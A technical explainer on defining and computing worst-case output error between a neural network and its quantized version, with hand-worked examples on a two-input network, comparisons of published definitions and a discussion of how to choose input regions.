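# Robust error bounds for quantized neural networks: defining, computing and using the worst-case error over an input region

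## What quantization does to a network

Quantization reduces the memory and energy a neural network needs by storing its numbers in fewer bits. A trained network consists of many numbers, usually 16 or 32 bits long, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Quantization replaces each number with a nearby value from a small, evenly spaced set, so that eight or even four bits are enough to store it. As a result, the quantized network's outputs differ slightly from those of the original.

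A robust error bound is a number that the difference between the original and quantized networks' outputs provably never exceeds, for any input in a stated region. "Robust" here means that the bound holds for every input in the region, not that the network resists attackers. Such a bound matters most when the quantized network runs in a car or a medical device, where one bad output can do harm even if the average error is small.

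### Why people quantize, and to how many bits

Networks are usually quantized to save memory. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026). The 16-bit version needs at least two 80 GB graphics processors, while the 4-bit version fits on one. Memory is much scarcer on microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside sensors and appliances, which often have only a few hundred kilobytes. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing 32-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers reduces memory use by a factor of 4 and the energy of a multiplication by a factor of about 20.

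Eight-bit integers are standard on microcontrollers, as *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* (2026) notes, though the lost resolution can degrade results, especially when the output is a measurement. For language models, *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) calls 4 bits the most widely adopted setting. Models described as 4-bit rarely use 4 bits throughout. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, reports that three recent models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's 4-bit release, use 4-bit numbers for their "expert" weights (most of the model's weights, only some of which are used for any given word) and keep more sensitive parts at higher precision.

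Many of these 4-bit formats have unevenly spaced values. The common floating-point one, FP4, can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, all multiplied by a shared scale factor. Of the 4-bit formats in use, Jokar counts only the integer one, INT4, as evenly spaced. Everything below assumes even spacing, as do most published methods for proving error bounds.

### A network small enough to work by hand

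A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In matrix form, hidden layer i computes

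xⁱ = ReLU(Wⁱxⁱ⁻¹ + bⁱ),

and the output layer computes the same weighted sum without the ReLU. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive, the whole network is a linear function of its input. The original network f is therefore a patchwork of linear pieces that meet at creases.

In a classifier, each output is the score of one class. A network that reads handwritten digits has ten outputs, and the program that uses it picks the digit with the highest score. Quantization changes all ten scores a little, but the answer changes only if a different score becomes the highest.

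Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, a paper about proving error bounds, use an example network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(−0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂)
f(x) = 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂

The example network shows the arithmetic but not the choice between classes, because it has a single output. At x = (0.6, 0.4), the first hidden neuron computes 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64. The second computes −0.42 + 0.32 = −0.10, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.192.

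### Scaling, rounding and clamping

To quantize a number x, choose a total number of bits Q and a number of fractional bits F. Multiply x by 2^F, round to the nearest integer, and clamp the result, meaning that anything beyond the largest or smallest integer that fits in Q bits becomes that largest or smallest integer:

q = clamp(round(2^F · x)).

The integer q stands for the value q/2^F. Signed integers run from −2^(Q−1) to 2^(Q−1) − 1, and unsigned ones from 0 to 2^Q − 1.

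With Q = 4 and F = 2, the weight 1.2 scales to 4.8, which rounds to 5. Clamping leaves 5 unchanged because it lies inside the signed range of −8 to 7. The stored integer 5 represents 5/4 = 1.25. The same steps apply to the other weights in the example.

| Original weight | Times 4 | Stored integer | Value it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| −0.2 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.25 |
| −0.7 | −2.8 | −3 | −0.75 |
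| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3 | 0.75 |

Neighbouring values are 2^−F = 0.25 apart, so rounding can move a number by at most half of that, 0.125. (All six weights here happen to move by exactly 0.05.)

The error from clamping has no such limit. A weight of 2.3 scales to 9.2, rounds to 9 and is clamped to 7, which represents 1.75, an error of 0.55. Adding fractional bits without increasing Q makes clamping errors worse, because the steps become finer but the range shrinks. With Q = 4 and F = 3, the largest value is 0.875, so the weight 1.2 no longer fits.

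In most software, the step doesn't have to be a power of two. Abushahla and colleagues give a general form in which the step can be any positive number s, and an integer offset z, the zero-point, shifts the grid to cover data that is not symmetric around zero. One common method of choosing the range cuts it off at, say, the 99th percentile of the values seen on sample data. This causes large clamping errors on a few extreme values but reduces the rounding errors on the rest. This trade-off is much of the difficulty in quantizing large language models, where a whole group of numbers shares one scale. Jokar describes how a single extreme value stretches the grid and leaves the ordinary values in its group with coarse steps.

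### Where the error enters

Quantization converts the input to integers as well as the weights and biases, and in many deployments it also converts the values passed between layers. In the *QEBVerif* example, each input is an unsigned 4-bit integer from 0 to 15. The original network receives that integer divided by 15, so its inputs run from 0 to 1. The quantized network treats the integer as having four fractional bits, which is equivalent to dividing it by 16. Hidden values are unsigned with Q = 4 and F = 2, so they range from 0 to 3.75 in steps of 0.25.

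For the input (9, 6), the original network gets (0.6, 0.4) and returns the 0.192 computed above. Introducing the changes one at a time shows what each contributes. (The second hidden neuron stays at zero throughout.)

| Version of the network | h₁ | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.192 | |
| Weights quantized | 0.65 | 0.1625 | −0.0295 |
| Inputs divided by 16 as well | 0.6094 | 0.1523 | −0.0102 |
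| Hidden values rounded as well | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.0273 |

The error at this input is 0.125 − 0.192 = −0.067. Rounding a single hidden value causes almost as much error as quantizing all the weights. The proportions differ at other inputs. At (10, 7), the first hidden value rounds up to 0.75 instead of down, and the total error shrinks to −0.0245.

Clamping adds no error here, because its lower limit of zero has the same effect as the original network's ReLU and no hidden value gets near the upper limit of 3.75. In a network where a hidden value exceeds the upper limit, the quantized neuron stays at that limit, so the error grows as the original neuron's value rises.

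In a deeper network, each layer multiplies the errors it receives by its own weights and adds new rounding errors. Some of these errors cancel, but Abushahla and colleagues warn that the accumulated error can still change the predicted class, and that the risk rises as the number of bits falls.

### Weight-only and full quantization

Weight-only quantization stores the weights and biases in few bits and leaves the values between layers at 16 or 32 bits. Language models on personal computers mostly work this way. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) describes how their software expands the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit floating-point numbers inside each multiplication. The smaller weights save memory, but the arithmetic still runs at 16-bit speed.

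Full quantization also stores the values between layers in few bits, which lets the chip multiply low-bit numbers. On the Apple chips that *Integer-Exact Microscaling* studies, 8-bit integer multiplication runs at about twice the 16-bit rate, but only when both factors are integers. Large models are also starting to use fewer bits for the values between layers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines 4-bit expert weights with 8-bit values between layers, according to *VR-SparseQuant* (2026).

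The choice between weight-only and full quantization strongly affects how hard the error is to bound. After weight-only quantization, f̂ is still an ordinary ReLU network with slightly different weights, so it is the same kind of function as f. After full quantization, each hidden neuron's output is a staircase function of its input, which stays constant over an interval and then jumps by a whole step. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) point out in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that the number of flat pieces grows exponentially with the number of bits, which makes the linear-programming techniques that work well on ordinary ReLU networks extremely inefficient.

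### The rounding rule is part of the network

Some hardware truncates instead of rounding to the nearest integer, dropping all bits after the last one kept. The error can then approach a full step instead of half a step. If truncation always rounds down, its errors also all have the same sign, whereas the errors of rounding to nearest tend to cancel in long sums. *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018), a textbook on programmable chips, recommends rounding to nearest for both reasons.

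In the example, rounding down everywhere turns the weight 1.2 into 1.0, the weight 0.7 into 0.5, and the hidden value at (9, 6) into 0.25. The output falls to 0.0625 and the error nearly doubles, to −0.1295. Truncating towards zero would turn the weight −0.2 into 0 and remove that connection.

The rule for rounding ties also affects the error. At the input (9, 5), the first hidden value, measured in quarters, is exactly 2.5 before rounding. Rounding ties up gives 3 and a network error of −0.0085, while rounding them to the even integer gives 2 and an error of −0.071. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) round ties to the even integer in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*. Zhang and colleagues say only "round-to-nearest", but the largest error they report for inputs within one step of (9, 6) is 0.067, which is correct only if ties are rounded up.

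Numbers that are too large for the format cause a similar problem. Simple integer hardware wraps them around instead of clamping them. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) gives the example of 127 + 1 becoming −128 in 8 bits. The earlier weight of 2.3 would likewise become −1.75 instead of 1.75. AMD's *Overview of Arbitrary Precision Fixed Point Data Types*, documentation for a chip-design tool, lists truncation and wrap-around as the defaults. A bound proved for rounding and clamping does not apply to a chip built with those defaults unless someone also shows that the two schemes behave alike on the inputs in question.

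### What a test score leaves open

Developers usually judge a quantized network by running it on a test set. Abushahla and colleagues define the task of quantization as minimizing the average loss on the test inputs within a memory limit. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of openly released language models, reports that storing the largest model's experts in 8 bits changes its mean score on three benchmarks by 0.05 points. This is good evidence about typical use, but the mean score doesn't measure how far the output moved on any particular question, let alone on questions outside the benchmarks.

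Trying every input works for the small example, which has only 16 × 16 = 256 of them, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each. If every pixel of one mid-grey image can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3^784 variants, roughly 10^374. Testing only some of the inputs is not enough either, because the error can differ greatly between nearby inputs. When ties are rounded up, the example network's error is −0.067 at (9, 6) and −0.0085 at (9, 5), one step away.

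A property proved for the original network may not hold after quantization. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier researchers who constructed a network that satisfies a formal requirement at one numerical precision but violates it at another, and who found the same discrepancy in networks used in practice.

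## Defining the error between the two networks

The error at a single input x is the quantized network's output minus the original's:

e(x) = f̂(x) − f(x).

A negative error means the quantized network's output is too low. A network with ten outputs has ten such differences at every input, and a norm, written ‖e(x)‖, combines them into one number, the size of the error. With a single output, the size is the absolute value of the error.

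The worst-case error is the largest size that occurs anywhere in the input region X:

E(X) = sup ‖e(x)‖, over all x in X.

"Sup" is short for supremum, the smallest number that none of the errors exceeds. If X contains finitely many inputs, the supremum is the largest error.

An error bound is any number ε that someone has proved to be at least as large as E(X). The worst-case error is a fixed number, though usually nobody knows it. Error bounds are plentiful, because every number above a valid bound is also a valid bound, and a better method can often find a smaller one. Testing approaches the worst-case error from the other side:

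largest error found by testing ≤ E(X) ≤ ε.

If testing finds an error of 0.06 and a proof gives an upper bound of 0.07, a tighter proof could lower the bound by at most 0.01. If the proof instead gives a bound of 5, either the bound is loose or the tests missed a much larger error, and we can't tell which from these two numbers alone.

### Nine inputs worked by hand

The example network from the previous section is small enough to find the worst-case error by trying everything. Take as the region all integer inputs (a, b) within one step of (9, 6), so that a is 8, 9 or 10 and b is 5, 6 or 7. The second hidden neuron outputs zero at all nine inputs, in both networks, which leaves two short formulas:

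f = 0.024a − 0.004b
f̂ = round((5a − b)/16)/16

| Input | f | (5a − b)/16 | f̂ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 5) | 0.172 | 2.1875 | 0.125 | −0.047 |
| (8, 6) | 0.168 | 2.125 | 0.125 | −0.043 |
| (8, 7) | 0.164 | 2.0625 | 0.125 | −0.039 |
| (9, 5), ties rounded up | 0.196 | 2.5 | 0.1875 | −0.0085 |
| (9, 5), ties to even | 0.196 | 2.5 | 0.125 | −0.071 |
| (9, 6) | 0.192 | 2.4375 | 0.125 | −0.067 |
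| (9, 7) | 0.188 | 2.375 | 0.125 | −0.063 |
| (10, 5) | 0.220 | 2.8125 | 0.1875 | −0.0325 |
| (10, 6) | 0.216 | 2.75 | 0.1875 | −0.0285 |
| (10, 7) | 0.212 | 2.6875 | 0.1875 | −0.0245 |

Zhang and colleagues report a largest error of 0.067 for this region. It occurs at (9, 6), where the quantized network's output is too low. (Their printed formula for the maximum leaves out the absolute value. Since all nine errors are negative, the formula as printed would give −0.0085.)

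Because of the tie at (9, 5), rounding to even raises the worst-case error to 0.071, so whether an error bound of 0.07 holds depends on the tie rule. Ties are not rare when the numbers are this small. For example, 16 of the 256 possible inputs produce a tie in the first hidden neuron.

In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) give another example whose result depends on how a tie is rounded. Their small classifier changes its answer at the input (0.7, 0) after 4-bit quantization. The quantization step is 1/15, so 0.7 is exactly 10.5 steps, which they round to 11. Rounding to the even integer, 10, would leave the answer unchanged.

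The same region shows why the definition uses a supremum. Suppose inputs between the grid points were allowed and f̂ did not round them. Near the point (9.4, 7), the hidden value approaches 2.5 from below while f approaches 0.1976, so the size of the error approaches 0.0726. If ties round up, it never reaches that value, because f̂ jumps to the next step at that point. The size of the error then has no maximum over the region, but its supremum is 0.0726.

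### Published definitions

Cooke, Mo and Xiang (2023), in *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression*, define the "guaranteed quantization error" as the supremum of ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ over a closed and bounded set of inputs. Despite its name, this is the worst-case error itself, and they then look for an upper bound γ on it. Their definition covers only quantized weights and biases, uses the same input for both networks, and does not specify the norm.

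*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) had already defined the same quantity for any two networks with matching inputs and outputs, including a compressed network with fewer layers than the original. One formula in the paper, as printed, takes the supremum over every pair of outputs the two networks can produce, even from different inputs. On the nine inputs above, with ties rounded up, that formula would give 0.095, the difference between f's highest output, 0.22, and f̂'s lowest, 0.125. It would also give an error of 0.056 between f and itself. The paper's text and final formula both specify the same input for the two networks, so this is presumably a mistake.

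Zhang and colleagues define the bound directly, without naming the worst-case error. They fix an integer input x̂ and a radius r, and take as the region every integer input whose coordinates each lie within r of those of x̂. A number ε is then a quantization error bound if every input x̂′ in the region satisfies

‖2^(−F_h) · N̂(x̂′) − f(x′)‖∞ < ε.

Here N̂ is the quantized network before its output is rescaled, F_h is the number of fractional bits in its hidden values, and x′ is the integer input divided by the width of the input range, which is 15 in the example. The subscript ∞ stands for the max norm, which here is the largest absolute error among the outputs.

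Because the inequality is strict, 0.067 is not a bound for the nine inputs, but every larger number is. Under Cooke and colleagues' version, 0.067 would also be a bound. The two versions differ only at this exact value, where an exact solver checking the strict inequality would return (9, 6) as a counterexample.

A more practical difference is that Zhang and colleagues' definition leads to a yes-or-no question about a given ε, while Cooke and colleagues' leads to calculating a number. A yes-or-no method can still narrow down the worst-case error if it is run with several values of ε. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried nine values between 0.5 and 5 and found an interval containing the worst-case error for each region.

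### Where the phrase comes from

Zhang and colleagues also call what they verify a "robust error bound", a term they credit to *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (Li, Drummond and Duncan, 2021). Its abstract describes bounds "holding robustly for all inputs in specified sets". Control engineers use "robust" in the same sense, and Li, Drummond and Duncan also take their mathematical tools from that field.

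Li and colleagues start from a more general problem, which they call the similarity problem: given two networks f₁ and f₂ with inputs x₁ and x₂, find the smallest non-negative coefficients for which

‖f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)‖² ≤ γ + γ₁‖x₁‖² + γ₂‖x₂‖² + γ₃‖x₁ − x₂‖²

holds for all allowed inputs. They find the coefficients with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization. To bound quantization error, they let f₂ be the quantized network and x₂ the rounded version of x₁. Letting f₂ be a pruned network, one with some of its weights set to zero, bounds the error from pruning instead.

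The right-hand side can grow with the input, so the guarantee may be stronger in one part of the region than in another. For random quantized networks with one input and one hidden layer, the average coefficients bound the squared error by 2.37 at x = 0 and by 3.52 at x = ±1. The square root of the right-hand side's largest value gives a single ε for the whole region, here about 1.9.

Anyone reusing this method should be careful with the rounding formula, which contains a misprint. With Δ for the step, sgn(s) for the sign of s and ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down to an integer, the printed formula is

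q(s) = sgn(s) · ⌊|s| · Δ⌋ / Δ.

With two fractional bits, Δ is 0.25 and a value of 1.2 becomes ⌊0.3⌋/0.25 = 0. The formula produces multiples of 4, although the text describes multiples of 0.25. The intended formula is

q(s) = sgn(s) · Δ · ⌊|s|/Δ⌋,

which turns 1.2 into 1.0. There is a second discrepancy for negative numbers. This corrected formula truncates −0.7 towards zero, giving −0.5, while the text speaks of the largest multiple of Δ below the input, which is −0.75.

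The proof requires q to round toward zero. It uses the inequality (s − q(s)) · q(s) ≥ 0 for the network's inputs, which fails whenever rounding moves a number away from zero. The resulting bound therefore doesn't automatically apply to a device that rounds its inputs to the nearest value or rounds negative inputs down.

### Choices that change the number

Different definitions of the worst-case error can give different values for the same pair of networks. Published definitions vary in what the quantized network rounds, what input it receives, and how the error is measured.

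| Work | What the quantized network rounds | Input it receives | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Weights, biases and input | The original's input, rounded | Squared Euclidean norm |
| Cooke and colleagues | Weights and biases | The original's input | Any norm |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights, biases, input and hidden values | The same integer, on a slightly different scale | Max norm, or the predicted class's error |
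| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | Weights, input and hidden values | The original's input, rounded | Highest margin of a changed answer |

The choice of norm can change which quantized network looks worse. The max norm is the largest error in any single output. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared errors, also rises when many outputs are slightly wrong. Suppose one quantized classifier gets all ten scores wrong by 0.1, and another gets one score wrong by 0.3 and the rest right. The second has the larger error under the max norm (0.3 against 0.1), but the first has the larger error under the Euclidean norm (0.316 against 0.3).

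A Euclidean bound is also a max-norm bound. Multiplying a max-norm bound on ten outputs by √10, about 3.2, gives a Euclidean bound. Li and colleagues use a squared norm, which also changes the units, so an error of 0.067 appears as 0.0045.

The max norm is easy to calculate with. A layer's weights can multiply an error measured in this norm by at most the largest row sum of absolute weights, which is 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 for the example's hidden layer. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) uses such sums to bound the difference between two networks over a whole box of inputs.

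For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues replace the max norm over all outputs with the error in the score of one class, the one the original network predicts at the region's centre. This error is never larger than the max norm and is often smaller, but bounding it doesn't limit how much the other scores can change. If the predicted class leads by 0.2 and its score can move by only 0.1, another class's score could still rise by 1 and overtake it. The class is also fixed across the region, even at inputs where the original network predicts a different one.

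Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the largest margin with which f̂ chooses a class that f does not, instead of bounding the errors in the scores. They argue that exact scores matter less in a classifier. Their measure is sensible if the scores are only used to pick a class, but it would not suit a network whose output is a steering angle or a dose.

**Absolute or relative error.** All the score-based definitions above use absolute error, in the units of the network's output, so whether an error is large depends on those units. Cooke and colleagues calculate an error of 0.5008 for a random network whose weights they truncate to four decimal places, and call it very small compared with the range of the network's outputs.

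Dividing the absolute error by the original output gives the relative error, which is 35% at (9, 6) in the example. When the original output is near zero, the relative error can be large even if the absolute error is small. At (1, 1), f is 0.025 and f̂ is 0, so the relative error is 100%, although the absolute error is less than half of that at (9, 6). Where f is exactly zero, the relative error is undefined. Dividing by a fixed number, such as the range of outputs in normal use, avoids both problems.

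The error includes the effect of the device's input rounding if the original network f receives x and the quantized network f̂ receives the rounded x, but not if both receive the same real-valued input. The first definition is better for measuring how far the deployed device's output can differ from the original network's output on unrounded data.

In Zhang and colleagues' setup, f divides the shared integer by 15 and f̂ divides it by 16, so f̂ in effect receives an input about 6% smaller. They report a maximum error of 0.0442 for weight-only quantization. Enumeration shows that this maximum occurs at (10, 5), where f is 0.22 and the network with quantized weights gives 45/256 = 0.1758. If both networks divide by 15, the largest error falls to 0.0328, at (10, 7), so about a quarter of the reported error comes from the mismatch in scale and not from the weights.

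The effect is similar under full quantization. If both networks divide their inputs by 16, the largest error falls from 0.067 to 0.055, or from 0.071 to 0.059 with ties rounded to even. This mismatch should count as part of the error only if the device actually reads its inputs as sixteenths. The mismatch matters much less in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which use 8-bit inputs. The divisors there are 255 and 256, so the inputs differ by only 0.4%.

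A quantized network computes with integers, so subtracting its raw output from a real number gives a meaningless result. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the output by 2^(−F_h). In the example, their unscaled output at (9, 6) is 0.5, and multiplying by 2^(−2) gives the correct value of 0.125.

Cooke and colleagues' formulas, as printed, use the stored integers as weights without converting them back to the original scale. For the example at (0.6, 0.4), they would give an output of 2.6, compared with 0.192 from the original network, and nearly all of that error would come from the difference in scale. Their own numerical example does not have this problem because its weights are truncated decimals, which are already on the original scale.

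### Robustness to attack and accuracy

Quantization error is the difference between the outputs of two networks, the original and the quantized one, at the same input, whereas adversarial robustness concerns whether a small change to the input can cause a large change in a single network's output. Debbas and colleagues write that bounding quantization error "differs fundamentally from robustness verification".

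The nine inputs illustrate the difference between robustness and quantization error. With ties rounded up, moving from (9, 6) to any of the other eight changes f by at most 0.028 and f̂ by at most 0.0625, while the quantization error is 0.067. An exact copy of a very fragile network has no quantization error but is just as fragile. A network that always outputs the same number is perfectly robust, but its output may be far from the original network's.

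Li and colleagues' similarity problem covers both cases. With two different networks and matching inputs, it bounds the error between them. They point out that the same network can also be used twice, and the inequality then limits how much its output varies within the region.

An error bound does carry some robustness over from one network to the other. If ε bounds the error at both x and x′, then

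|f̂(x′) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + 2ε

for each output. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a link in practice, using 90 regions around MNIST digits. The 8-bit version of a small network was more robust than the 4-bit version, and its quantization errors were generally much smaller. They suspect a correlation, though two versions of one network are thin evidence for it.

Nor does a small quantization error mean that the answer is right, because e(x) compares f̂ with f and not with the truth. If both networks misread a 7 as a 1 with identical scores, the error is zero. For a network that estimates some quantity with true value y, the two kinds of error combine as

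|f̂(x) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + ε.

This is an upper limit, and quantization sometimes moves an output closer to the correct answer. The largest MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues tested classified 97.97% of images correctly before quantization and 98.05% after quantization to six bits.

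## Choosing the input region

An error bound applies only to the region for which someone proved it, and the same two networks can have very different worst-case errors in different regions. Trying all 256 inputs of the two-input example network, with ties rounded up as in the rest of this section, gives these results:

| Region of inputs (a, b) | Number of inputs | Worst-case error | Where it occurs |
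|---|---|---|---|
| Within one step of (9, 6) | 9 | 0.067 | (9, 6) |
| a greater than b | 120 | 0.100 | (13, 12) |
| All inputs | 256 | 0.200 | (13, 15) |

A bound of 0.07 is correct for the first region but too low by a factor of almost three for the last. The second hidden neuron causes the difference. At (13, 15), it outputs 0.19 in the original network, but the quantized network computes 0.09 and rounds it to zero. Analyzing only the nine inputs near (9, 6) cannot reveal this error because the neuron outputs zero at all of them.

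### Boxes around single inputs

Most published experiments use a small box around one data point. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with boxes of radius 3 around 30 randomly chosen test images. They also tested it on ACAS Xu, a family of small five-input networks that advise pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions, using boxes with radii from 3 to 26 around five points.

For an 8-bit image, a box of radius 3 contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 3 on the 0–255 brightness scale. If the image shows a digit, the box includes copies with faint noise but not a copy shifted sideways by one pixel, because the shift changes pixels at the edges of strokes by much more than 3.

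Such boxes cover a tiny share of the input space. Five 8-bit inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations. A box of radius 3 contains 7⁵ = 16,807 of them, or one in 65 million, and a box of radius 26 contains 0.04%. For MNIST, a box of radius 3 covers a share of about 10⁻¹²²⁵, and boxes around all 10,000 test images together cover a share almost as small. Almost all the images outside these boxes are random noise that no scanner would produce, but they also include nearly every digit that people will write in future.

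### The whole range, a list or a condition

Cooke and colleagues argue for using the whole input range as the region. Developers usually rescale inputs to lie between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1, so a box with those bounds contains every input the network will receive. Their worst-case error of 0.5008 holds for all inputs from 0 to 1.

An error bound over the whole rescaled range covers every input only if the rescaling enforces the limits. Dividing by the largest value in the training data does not, because a new reading 10% above that value becomes 1.1. The bound doesn't cover that reading unless the device clips it to 1. The whole range also contains combinations of input values that never occur in practice, and the worst-case error may occur at one of them.

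A condition can remove those combinations. If the first sensor in the example always reads higher than the second, the region shrinks to the inputs with a greater than b, and the worst-case error falls from 0.200 to 0.100. Someone then has to show that the condition always holds, or the device has to check it for each input. Some conditions are hard to check in use. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the inputs that the original network classifies with high confidence, but a device that runs only the quantized network can't calculate that confidence.

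The region can also be a finite list, such as a test set. Running both networks on every item gives the exact worst-case error for the list, but no guarantee for any other input.

Running the network on every input is practical even for some fairly large regions. One run of an ACAS Xu network takes about 13,000 multiplications, so a computer can try all 16,807 inputs in a box of radius 3 in about a second. A graphics card can handle the 418 million inputs at radius 26. Proof methods are necessary when the network has many input variables, as with images, or when the inputs vary continuously.

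### Between the grid points

Zhang and colleagues' regions contain only integer inputs, which suits data that arrives as integers, such as pixels from an 8-bit camera. A bound over integer inputs is not enough if f is meant to describe the correct response to an unrounded measurement.

A device might approximate f(x) = 2x for x between 0 and 1 by rounding x to the nearest quarter and then doubling the result exactly. The error is zero at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so every positive number is an error bound on these five points. But at x = 0.36, the device rounds to 0.25 and returns 0.5, while f returns 0.72. The worst-case error over the whole interval is 0.25.

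A grid bound can be extended to the points in between if we know how steep f is. Let q(x) be the rounded input, s the step between grid points, and L the most that f can change per unit of input. Then

|f̂(q(x)) − f(x)| ≤ |f̂(q(x)) − f(q(x))| + |f(q(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε + L·s/2.

The first term is the error at a grid point, which ε bounds. The second is the change in f over at most half a step. In the doubling example, ε can be as small as we like, L is 2 and s is 0.25. This gives 0.25, which is correct.

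In the two-input network near (9, 6), f changes by 0.024 per step of a and 0.004 per step of b, so half a step in both can change f by up to 0.014. If the device rounds real-valued readings to the nine grid points, the worst-case error rises from 0.067 to 0.081. Readings with a just below 9.5 and b at 5.5 round to (9, 6) and give errors arbitrarily close to 0.081.

Li and colleagues avoid this gap by using continuous boxes, as do Cooke and colleagues. Debbas and colleagues use a continuous box around a point for the original network, then round the coordinates of its lower and upper corners to get the box for the quantized network. This is sound because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the second box contains every rounded input from the first.

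A bound for a continuous box also holds at the grid points inside it, provided the networks and the rounding are the same. The box is therefore the safer choice if it is unclear what inputs f will receive, although its bound may be larger than necessary for the grid points alone.

### A bound that changes with the input

A single ε has to cover the worst input in the region, even if the error is much smaller elsewhere. Li and colleagues' bound from the previous section can vary with the input. For quantization it reads

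‖f(x₁) − f̂(x₂)‖² ≤ γ + γ₁‖x₁‖² + γ₂‖x₂‖² + γ₃‖x₁ − x₂‖².

The constant γ applies everywhere, including at zero. The terms with γ₁ and γ₂ let the bound rise as either input moves away from zero. The last term allows for a difference between the two inputs. Under quantization, this difference is only the input's rounding error.

Li and colleagues report average coefficients for 100 random quantized networks at each depth, all with one input between −1 and 1. Taking square roots gives bounds on the error itself:

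| Hidden layers | Bound at x = 0 | Bound at x = ±1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 5.27 | 6.95 | 32% |
| 3 | 23.6 | 27.5 | 16% |
| 4 | 104 | 110 | 5% |

The varying bound is somewhat better than a constant for shallow networks but hardly better for four-layer networks, where γ dominates. It is most useful for systems such as a controller whose inputs are usually near zero but occasionally reach the edge of the range.

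None of the coefficients can be negative, so the bound can only rise with distance from zero, and it rises equally in every direction. If the largest errors occur near zero, a constant bound works just as well. It helps to shift the inputs so that zero is the usual operating point.

In one example, Li and colleagues got a looser bound when they dropped the condition that x₂ is the rounded x₁. The bound then also has to hold when the original network receives x₁ = 1 and the quantized network receives x₂ = −1, and in that case the outputs differ mostly because the inputs do.

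The γ₃ term can tighten the bound when the two networks may receive different inputs. Suppose both networks return their input. If the inputs can be any two numbers between −1 and 1, a constant bound on the squared error must be at least 4, even though the networks are identical. Setting γ₃ to 1 and the other coefficients to 0 also gives a valid bound, which is zero whenever the inputs are equal.

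The gap between the inputs has a large effect on the bound in Li and colleagues' experiments with pairs of unrelated random networks. With their average coefficients for one hidden layer, the bound on the squared difference is 62 when the inputs are 1 and −1, but 2.1 when both are 1. Someone with only an untied bound can therefore still insert the true gap between the inputs, which is at most one step for a single rounded input.

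### Splitting the region

If the bound for a region is too loose, one remedy is to split the region into parts, bound the error on each part and take the largest bound. This is a valid bound for the whole region as long as the parts cover it.

The doubling example shows why splitting the input interval helps. A crude method finds the range of each network's outputs and subtracts one range from the other. Over the whole interval, both ranges run from 0 to 2, which gives an error bound of 2. On each half, the ranges are 1 wide and the bound is 1. Quarters give a bound of 0.5. Eight parts, cut at the points where the rounded input jumps, give 0.25, which is the worst-case error.

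Teuber and colleagues split a region in half whenever their check fails, along the input they estimate most influences the bounds. They say smaller parts are easier to check because the inputs vary less and fewer neurons can switch between zero and positive, so the method has to approximate less. Cooke and colleagues propose using the Moore–Skelboe algorithm, a standard search method that always splits the part with the highest bound, since only splitting that part can lower the overall maximum.

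The computation needed for splitting grows with the number of inputs. Halving every input's range once creates 32 parts for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶, for MNIST, which has 784. Choosing the splits carefully delays this growth but doesn't remove it. Splitting eventually reduces an integer grid, but not a continuous region, to single points, where running both networks gives the exact error.

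The bounds for the separate parts of the region are worth keeping. In the example, they would show that the error can reach 0.200 only when b is at least as large as a, and that it stays within 0.100 otherwise. Unlike Li and colleagues' formula, a list of bounds can show large errors wherever they occur in the region.

### How far large regions are within reach

Teuber and colleagues studied much larger regions, but for pruned rather than quantized networks. They tried to prove that the pruned network picks the same class as the original wherever the original is sufficiently confident. One set of networks classifies particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider using 16 inputs, and the regions were boxes of 0.1 to 3 standard deviations.

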